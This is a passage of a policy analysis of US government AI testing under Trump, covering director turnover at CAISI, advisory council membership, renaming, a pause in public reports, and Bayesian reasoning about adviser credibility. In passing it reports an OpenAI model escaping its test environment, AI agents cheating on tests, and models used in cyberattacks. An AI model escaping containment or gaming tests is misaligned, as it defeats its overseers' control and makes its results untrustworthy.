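Burns most likely lost the job because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk seven weeks earlier. The government was arguing in court that Anthropic's technology was dangerous, so putting a recent employee of the company in charge of testing AI would have been awkward. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but neither account describes that as a problem. The White House was not uniformly hostile to Anthropic, however. On April 17, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and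 the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met the company's chief executive, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as a sign of a thaw. By the time Burns lost the job, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model.

A conflict of interest is a reasonable alternative explanation. Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models and its competitors' models, and he could have gained from the results if he had kept any shares. The head of a small office that tests only a few companies' models would also have found it difficult to stay out of decisions about Anthropic. But neither account mentions shares, recusal or advice from ethics lawyers, and the conflict would have been just as visible when the department chose him.

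There is less evidence for a party label. Neither account mentions Burns's votes, donations or political opinions. Officials could still have associated him with the Democrats through Anthropic, because some already saw the company as a refuge for Biden's staff. On the day of the meeting with Wiles, the Washington Examiner published its documents on Matheny's time in the White House. An official who believed they revealed a network tied to Anthropic might have assumed Burns belonged to it. Nobody has shown that anyone involved in the decision read the article or reasoned this way.

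Officials were also renegotiating control of the center at about this time. In October, a senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation would have come in about April, the month Burns lost the job. Lutnick may have invited them before the dispute, which would explain how the White House came to have a say, or afterward, to avoid another one. The date in the report is too vague to show which.

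By September, Lutnick was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side" of the administration, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), which credits Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown with repairing the relationship. A candidate similar to Burns might now be acceptable if Burns lost the job over the quarrel with the company, but would probably still fail if the White House rejected him as part of a Democratic network. The government has not named a permanent director since then, so neither explanation has been tested.

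### Chris Fall, Arvind Raman and the vacant post

Fall was a safer choice politically. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first administration and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a technology research non-profit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He had more experience running scientific programs than most AI researchers have. His resignation became public on July 20, three months after his appointment.

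A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST on June 30, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, so the search had apparently begun before Fall's resignation became public. But in April the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" and said nothing about a short term. In July it also lacked the successor one might expect it to have ready for a planned handover. Perhaps the department intended a short appointment, but Fall left sooner than it wanted.

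Rivalries within the administration could also have made the job less attractive. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that officials were arguing in May over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should test advanced models. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and Bessent. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) later reported a divide between the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office, which a source called a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. None of these reports connects the disputes to Fall's resignation.

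Neither a party label nor the dispute with Anthropic explains Fall's departure well, since he had served Trump before and none of the reports links him to the company. His case suggests that turnover at the center would have been high even if officials hadn't been screened for their associations, although one case isn't enough to establish that.

Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026). Unlike Burns, he had Senate confirmation, though for the NIST post, not the center. In July, the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Almost sixteen weeks later, on November 8, the center still had only an acting director, ABC News reported. It had also stopped publishing its research.

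### Has the screening kept people away?

Counts of the leaders who left the institute vary. Straight Arrow News called Fall the third testing chief to leave in about a year but named only Fall and Burns. Kelly had left more than seventeen months before Fall, and according to the Commerce Department, Burns had not finished joining. By any count, no director stayed for more than a few months between April and November 2026, while the administration was deciding how to handle models that could carry out cyberattacks.

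There is less evidence about other staff. The Associated Press reported that the center had "experienced departures" but gave no number or reasons. Some staff may have left for better pay, to publish their work, or because they disliked the uncertainty about who would manage them. That uncertainty grew in October, when the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House.

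A researcher at an AI company who saw what happened to Burns might well decide not to apply. They would have to give up a good salary for a job they could lose within a week because of something already on their résumé. But there is no public record of how many people applied, declined or withdrew. The center's small budget and uncertain future would also discourage candidates with no connection to Anthropic or the Democrats, so the long vacancy is only weak evidence of screening.

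Screening could leave the center with less AI expertise even if it eventually fills every post. Burns, the department's first choice in April, had worked at two leading AI companies. Of his two replacements, one had run a government science office and the other an engineering faculty. Either may be a better manager than Burns, and a director can rely on technical staff, but the center would need to hire those staff from much the same companies and non-profits.

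## Who sits on presidential and departmental AI councils

Members of an advisory council usually keep their regular jobs and meet a few times a year, so officials can choose people who would never leave a company or university to run the testing institute. A council's membership is therefore fairly good evidence of whom an administration wants to hear from.

### Three councils and a change of president

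Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced 22 members in April 2024. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) made him chair and let him appoint or dismiss members as he liked. He exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), citing its sensitive subject. Members served as representatives of their organizations rather than as temporary government employees, so an AI executive could openly speak for an AI company.

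The department's notice required appointments "without regard to political affiliation", but both elected officials on the board, Maryland governor Wes Moore and Seattle mayor Bruce Harrell, were Democrats. Another member, Arati Prabhakar, was Biden's science adviser.

The board lasted just under nine months. On January 20, 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the acting secretary dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee, citing "the misuse of resources" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*). In March the department listed the AI board among eight bodies it would abolish under an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy.

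Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, accepted that every president has "the right to their own advisors" but objected to removing everyone from the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees before replacements were ready. His letter, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), listed more than 30 committees, including ones on towing, boating and aviation security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hack of American telecommunications companies, when its members were removed.

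The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) has a firmer legal basis. Congress required it in a 2020 law, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024). The Commerce Secretary appoints members for three years and can give them a second term. In 2022 the Department of Commerce chose the first 27 members from public nominations. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo added four more in 2024. Two of them, Aneesh Chopra and Beth Cobert, had held senior posts under President Obama.

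These Biden-era appointees were still at work after Trump returned, and on January 28, 2025, eight days after the dismissals at DHS, they approved recommendations for him on ten AI priorities. Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025) lists competitiveness and innovation first among the report's themes, so the committee was evidently trying to be useful to the new administration. The law that created the committee was part of a defense bill that Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto. FedScoop mistakenly credits him with signing it.

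The terms of the committee's first members ran out in 2025. NIST has since invited nominations and says it may ask members for advice on topics in Trump's AI Action Plan. Its website doesn't name the current members but gives an email address for requesting the list. Without a public list, it is hard to compare the committee's membership under two presidents, which would be the best test of how appointments have changed.

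PCAST covers all of science and technology, and each president normally appoints a new one. Trump ordered a new council in January 2025 but didn't name its first 13 members until March 25, 2026. He could still add up to 11 more. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios are the co-chairs. Trump's order requires "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", according to the American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026).

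### Members by background

SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reproduces the official list of DHS board members with their job titles, and the Commerce Department's list of the first NAIAC members includes their employers. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) gives only the names of PCAST members, so their jobs come from news reports such as NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council*.

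| Main background | DHS board, 2024 | NAIAC, 2022 | Trump's PCAST, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company executive, founder or staff | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Investor | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Academic | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Civil society | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Public official | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AI risk researcher | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 27 | 13 |

Each person appears once, under their main job at the time of appointment. The company row includes founders who no longer run their firms and the head of a software trade association. Civil society covers charities, think tanks and a trade union's technology institute. An AI risk researcher is someone whose main job is to study the dangers of advanced AI at a university, non-profit or government body. The count leaves out PCAST's co-chairs and the four people who joined NAIAC in 2024.

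Some of these choices are debatable. Marc Andreessen is the only PCAST member in the investor row, but Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the entrepreneur David Friedberg have also founded investment firms. Moving them to that row would give three investors and nine company people. Either way, 12 of the 13 members (92%) come from business, compared with 59% of the DHS board and 48% of NAIAC. The one academic, the Nobel-winning physicist John Martinis, also co-founded a quantum computing company.

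The zeros for AI risk researchers depend more on how the term is defined. Dario Amodei, who sat on the DHS board, did AI safety research before he ran Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury, also on that board, leads a non-profit that tests AI systems for harmful behavior. Two NAIAC members, Liz O'Sullivan and Navrina Singh, ran start-ups that help other companies check their AI. Under a broad definition, the count would therefore be at least two on each Biden-era body and still zero on Trump's PCAST.

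The three bodies also had different purposes. The DHS board advised on infrastructure, so it included the heads of Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman. Trump's PCAST includes the heads of a nuclear company and a fusion company, who are there more for energy than for AI.

Biden's PCAST is a fairer comparison for Trump's. *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (Mervis, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Biden's 30 members belonged to the National Academies, whose existing members elect new ones for achievements in science, engineering or medicine. At least three of Trump's 13 members, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, belong to the engineering academy (National Academies, *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). Trump's council looks more technical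 when judged by academy membership than by employer, but the gap with Biden's is still wide.

### AI risk advice after Sacks

Sacks left his job as Trump's AI adviser in early 2026 and moved to PCAST. In June, Axios reported that he had stepped back from daily work, that his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, and that influence was passing to a wider group, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was said to be "carrying the torch" for Sacks and Krishnan. Sacks still had access to Trump, as the postponement of the AI order in May had shown.

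In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force, a role DiMolfetta (2026) called AI czar in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who has chaired the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm; and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense and former Uber executive. The group has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

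The group first met officially on October 15 and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day clock that runs out in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it asked PCAST to evaluate risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both civilian and military or harmful uses
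- "model control and accountability"

These are largely the dangers that AI risk researchers emphasize, and the third presumably covers models that act against their developers' wishes. The list leaves out jobs and discrimination. The administration has accepted much of the researchers' agenda but given the work to a council with no such researcher on it. Sacks, one of its co-chairs, led the attack on "doomers", and two members, Brin and Mark Zuckerberg, have large stakes in companies whose models the report would cover. PCAST can still consult outside specialists, and because FACA applies to it, the public should eventually be able to read what it produces.

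The task force is also doing some work itself. Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on September's voluntary accord. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated", but the meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules.

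Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. That could bring back some of the perspectives represented on the DHS board, though consulting a group is a weaker commitment than giving it a seat. On November 8, ABC News carried a White House statement that still described the PCAST report as commissioned and gave no findings.

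### Turnover, industry, security or party

The change of president explains most of the departures. Trump has also long disliked advisory committees. In his first term he called for abolishing a third of those not required by law, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs*. *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that his personnel office dismissed members of the board by email in April 2026. If he had mainly wanted to remove Biden's AI advisers, NAIAC would have been an obvious target, yet its members were still voting on recommendations a week into his second term.

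Turnover doesn't explain whom Trump appointed instead, and the new PCAST best fits a preference for industry. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, described almost all of the 13 members as current or former chief executives of major technology companies. Biden also gave 13 of the 22 seats on the DHS board to people from companies, so the administrations differ less in their willingness to listen to industry than in whether they also appoint many people from outside it.

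The preference is also selective. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted that Trump left out Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Biden's DHS board included Altman and Amodei but nobody from Meta or Musk's X. Personal ties probably matter too, since Friedberg hosts a podcast with Sacks.

The evidence for a shift to security officials is mixed, because the offices in charge have changed more than the kind of people who run them. Clayton, Michael and Cairncross all hold security posts, and the shift followed months of incidents in which AI models carried out cyberattacks, which would push any government toward security officials. But Clayton is a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), and his confirmation hearing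 for the intelligence job was only in July. Kupor and Michael came from the technology industry.

Exclusion by party label is the weakest explanation for PCAST's membership. Trump appointed Huang and Su, who had both sat on Biden's DHS board, and left out Musk, who spent more than anyone else to get him elected in 2024. Full-time AI risk researchers were also missing from the DHS board and the original NAIAC, so Republican hostility alone can't explain their absence from PCAST.

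The argument for a party label is stronger for civil rights groups. Mayorkas said that the civil rights implications of AI "really are part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*. That gave Republicans the same reason to dislike the board as they had to dislike Biden's order. Trump's officials might have disbanded the board for that reason even if they had kept other DHS committees, but we can't tell, because they dismissed every committee's members on the same day.

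## Changes to the institute's name, mandate, publications and reporting line

Officials ended the DHS board by dismissing its members, but the testing institute kept at least some of its scientists. Paul Christiano, whose appointment in 2024 had led to the reported revolt at NIST, was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, according to Transformer. The Trump administration has instead changed the institute's name, its tasks, its freedom to publish and who its leaders report to.

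### From AISI to CAISI

The word "safety" was unpopular in the administration months before it was removed from the institute's name. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) noted that the institute's staff had not been invited to the Paris summit where Vance disparaged AI safety. Britain's Labour government announced after the summit that it would drop the word from its own institute's name, so Republicans were not alone in wanting a different name.

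Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. Cruz had made a similar complaint in 2024. This was a poor description of the institute, which wrote voluntary guidelines and had no power to limit what a company built.

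The statement made the center the industry's main government contact for testing. The center would help companies develop voluntary standards, test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and coordinate with defense and intelligence agencies. It would also compare American models with those of adversaries, search foreign models for backdoors (hidden means of access or control), and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

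Some of this was new, and some was old work under a new description.

| Area of work | Under AISI | Under CAISI | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Joint taskforce with security and health agencies | Same taskforce, enlarged | Mostly wording |
| American models | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | More testing |
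| Chinese models | No evaluations on NIST's list | Evaluations of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai models | New testing |
| Other countries | Network of AI safety institutes | Network continues without "safety" in its name; center also opposes foreign rules | Wording and policy |

The taskforce is the best evidence of continuity. AISI set it up to test AI for national security risks, with experts from the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies. It kept growing under CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Biden's order had already assigned chemical and biological risks to the institute, so the new list preserved some of the institute's most important tests.

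Chinese models were the main addition to the testing. NIST's list of the institute's publications goes back to late 2024 and includes no evaluation of a Chinese model before the one of DeepSeek in September 2025. A Democratic administration might well have added them too, because DeepSeek attracted wide attention only in January 2025. The evaluations also measure censorship. NIST reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was "highly censored in Chinese" but relatively uncensored in English.

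The 2025 list omits loss of human control, and the phrase "covert, malicious behavior" appears only in connection with adversaries' systems. Lutnick's department may have chosen the word "demonstrable" to exclude risks that critics considered hypothetical. But the words "such as" left room for other risks, and after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July 2026, officials could hardly call loss of control hypothetical. The center has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on tests.

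The center's stated priorities changed more than its tests did. In slides from March 2026, NIST gave it five focus areas: spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. Only secure deployment clearly requires staff to look for faults in American models. Officials of either party who want to sell American AI abroad have some reason to play down its faults.

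### "Ideological bias" and the research consortium

Trump's order of January 23, 2025, called for AI free of "ideological bias". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April the directive had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their outside partners. This brought a party's complaint into the research agenda fairly directly, since it was Republicans who accused chatbots of a left-wing slant. A well-designed test could still find a slant in either direction or none, so showing that politics had corrupted the research would require evidence of changed methods or findings.

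Many of those partners belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organizations that advised on how to measure AI. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in a Federal Register notice (NIST, 2026). The notice cites Trump's January 2025 order, his AI Action Plan and the 2020 law that created the National AI Advisory Committee.

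NIST reused much of the founding notice but removed its references to safety. In the 2023 text, reproduced in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2025), the agency sought metrics to encourage the development and "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", especially for the most capable systems. In the 2026 text, it seeks metrics "to promote the development and use of AI".

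The research topics changed less. In its announcement, NIST listed six task groups, including one on assessing AI's risks and another, run with an intelligence research agency, on misinformation and flawed reasoning in language models. It also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists health care, law enforcement and privacy among the consortium's other areas.

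NIST told members in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that "much" of the earlier work would continue. Outsiders can't easily check this. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

The FAQs also restrict what members can say about the consortium. Members may use one approved description, which calls for "innovative and secure" AI, and may share NIST's own announcements. NIST asks them to submit op-eds and similar pieces for clearance. The description includes a disclaimer that NIST endorses no product, so the agency may mainly want to stop companies from advertising their membership. But the restrictions could also discourage a university researcher from criticizing NIST's methods. It is unclear whether the original agreements contained similar restrictions.

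### The June 2026 order and the pause in publication

In early May 2026 the center seemed to be gaining importance. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing those agreements without explanation.

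On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave other agencies the lead on some of this work. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

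The order gives the Commerce Secretary only a consulting role, through NIST's director. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May left the Secretary out of the consultation and allowed up to 90 days of access, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order does not mention CAISI or tell anyone to stop publishing. A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible. During the pause, CAISI would continue testing and share results within the government. *Trump administration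 reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the pause as covering reports on the capabilities of leading models.

Officials cited security as the reason, because they feared that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use, what it does well and which safeguards fail. Secrecy also gives a developer time to fix a weakness before others learn of it. If only cleared officials will read a report, testers can use classified knowledge of real weapons or attacks in it.

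These reasons apply more strongly to some information than to others. Publishing a working method for defeating a safeguard is dangerous, but an overall score or a statement that a model failed a test helps an attacker much less, and may be enough for a hospital or bank deciding whether to use the model. The order's classified process also covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not by itself justify withholding everything CAISI learns about a model.

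### Objections from Congress and outside government

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

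Budd thus wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with secrecy as an exception. He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order is ambiguous, because the "determination" it assigns to the director may refer only to which models are covered.

Another objection concerned the agencies that would take over. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said some officials also believed that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The pause therefore risked ending public reports without producing better tests.

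ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By then the 60 days had passed, and the dispute was spreading from test results to the rules for testing. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for information about the voluntary testing framework.

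The government responded with 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described this as a very partial disclosure. Cairncross's office later refused to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secrecy about the rules is harder to justify than secrecy about a model's weaknesses. Some details of a test must stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. But if the public can't see the general criteria, it can't tell whether officials treat companies they like and companies they dislike the same way. That matters more than usual when the government is in court with Anthropic, one of the main companies it tests.

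### What the center published before and after

ABC News overstated the change when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Between late September 2025 and the pause, CAISI published at least three evaluations of Chinese models, one covering several DeepSeek models, one covering Kimi K2 Thinking and one covering DeepSeek V4 Pro. After the pause it published at least three more, of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Staff also released the practices for handling incidents and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

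CAISI's first evaluation after the pause was a full 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It is dated July 8, less than two weeks after Budd's letter, and NIST released it on July 17. The letter may have helped, but officials could also have intended from the start to exempt Chinese models from the pause.

These reports don't fit a policy of publishing only convenient results. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released. In a summary, NIST (2026) added that the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. The administration wants customers to choose American AI, so it would presumably have preferred worse results for Z.ai's model.

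The reports also weaken the case for keeping all cyber results secret. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dealt only with such capabilities. Officials evidently accept that general comparisons can be public. They could still defend treating American models differently, because an American company can often fix a weakness before release, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

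The center's reports rarely covered American models even before the pause. NIST's list includes an account of CAISI's work with leading American developers, but the most recent joint pre-deployment test with the British institute on the list dates from late 2024, under Biden, and no full evaluation of a single American model appears after that. The pause may have stopped reports that staff were preparing, but the public had been getting few reports on American models for well over a year. OpenAI and Anthropic include the British institute's findings in the documents they publish with their models. According to Transformer, the documents for GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

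### CAISSI and the move toward the White House

The center took its latest name, CAISSI, because Trump preferred the term "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence." IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported his promise to rename artificial intelligence at the end of September, and the center's name changed soon afterward. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reported that the change applied across the federal government, although some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. AI risk researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the new name is confusing for a center that mostly tests ordinary commercial models.

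NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and keeps the same emphasis on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

A more important change came at about the same time, though the evidence for it is news reports rather than a published order. On October 12, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November, ABC News described the arrangement as informal.

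Cairncross's role gives critics a specific reason to worry about the center's independence. He was one of the officials who had told CAISI to pause its public reports, and he would now directly supervise some of its leaders. Staff who expect him to object to a finding might soften it before he sees it, which would leave no evidence of interference. But the center was never independent, since Lutnick already controlled it and had reportedly invited both men to help manage it.

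The opposite view is that the center had too little influence to lose. Its staff seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's export controls took the model offline, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on what officials did. Advisers closer to the decision-makers might have more influence. The chief technology officer of the British institute also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute continues to find weaknesses that companies acknowledge publicly. In July, before anyone moved, CyberScoop reported that the White House was giving CAISI's work more importance.

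More influence might also bring more money. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the center's funding from its annual $10 million to about $15 million in 2026. This increase probably explains why Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the center's, while ABC News puts it at about eight times. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. In June, a House rule limited the authorization bill to $20 million a year, the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, so even strong supporters couldn't simply vote for more.

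The two views are compatible. Officials could listen to CAISSI's scientists more in private while allowing them to say less in public. That would improve the government's own decisions, but voters and companies would have to trust officials' account of the test results.

### Which changes does a party label explain?

A party label explains the language of 2025 fairly well. Lutnick's complaint about censorship, which he directed at an institute Biden had created, and the directive on "ideological bias" both drew on Republican grievances. The label explains less about the tests, most of which continued. The tasks on adoption and foreign regulation fit the administration's support for the AI industry, while the evaluations of Chinese models fit a rivalry with China that concerns both parties.

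The pause in publication is harder to attribute to partisanship. By June 2026 Trump's appointees had controlled the center for more than a year, and a Republican senator was asking them to let it publish. Fear of misuse is reason enough for some secrecy, and rivalry within the administration could explain why the order favored other agencies. Officials may also have distrusted CAISI because of its Biden-era origins or its work with Anthropic, but the reports on the pause contain no evidence of that.

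Rivalry explains the new reporting line even better, because the White House was taking control from a department run by another Trump appointee. If officials had seen CAISI's staff as Democrats, they would have had little reason to bring three of them into the White House.

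## What a party label does to the credibility of findings

People can discount a finding because of who produced it, even if no official has interfered with it. This can be rational, since someone who can't check a technical claim has to judge it partly by its source. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference the source should make.

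### The same warning from different advisers

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. An adviser tests the model and declares it either dangerous or safe. The listener believes that this adviser warns about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger after a warning is:

(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 67%

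Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The adviser would warn about 160 of the dangerous models and 80 of the safe ones, so 160 of the 240 warnings would be correct.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the listener considers the adviser an alarmist who warns about 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. The listener would then expect 190 correct warnings and 480 false alarms, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 20% to only 28% (190 ÷ 670). If the listener instead considers the adviser a skeptic who warns about 30% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones, they would expect 60 correct warnings and 16 false alarms, so a warning raises the probability to 79% (60 ÷ 76).

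The skeptic's warning is far more persuasive than the alarmist's, even though the skeptic misses most of the dangerous models and the alarmist misses hardly any. A warning's persuasiveness depends on how many times more likely the adviser is to give it when the model is dangerous than when it is safe. That ratio is 15 for the skeptic, 8 for the first adviser, and about 1.6 for the alarmist.

A finding that a model is safe is more persuasive from an alarmist than from a skeptic. An alarmist would call 10 of the dangerous models and 320 of the safe ones safe, so an alarmist's finding of safety lowers the probability of danger to 3% (10 ÷ 330). A skeptic would call 140 of the dangerous models and 784 of the safe ones safe, so the same finding from a skeptic lowers the probability only to 15% (140 ÷ 924).

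| Listener's view of the adviser | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Alarmist | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Skeptic | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

Two people who agree about a danger from AI can disagree after reading the same report. For example, both might put the probability of the danger at 20% before reading a warning from a government institute. One considers the institute's staff competent and impartial, while the other believes that the staff are Democrats and that Democrats exaggerate the dangers of AI. After reading the warning, the first puts the probability at 67% and the second at 28%. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and identity-protective cognition isn't needed to explain the difference.

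Both readers in this example still become more worried. A warning would reassure someone only if they thought the adviser warned about safe models more often than dangerous ones, perhaps to damage a good product on a rival's behalf. Although that sounds far-fetched, *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes how a rational voter who suspects the source can think better of a candidate after hearing something bad about them.

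The same arithmetic applies to the complaint that a few donors paid for much of the expert advice on AI risk. Independent warnings from two advisers as reliable as the balanced one would raise the probability to 94%, but it should stay at 67% if the second adviser only repeats the first. A senator therefore has good reason to ask whether advisers who agree reached their conclusions separately.

### Advice against an adviser's known leaning

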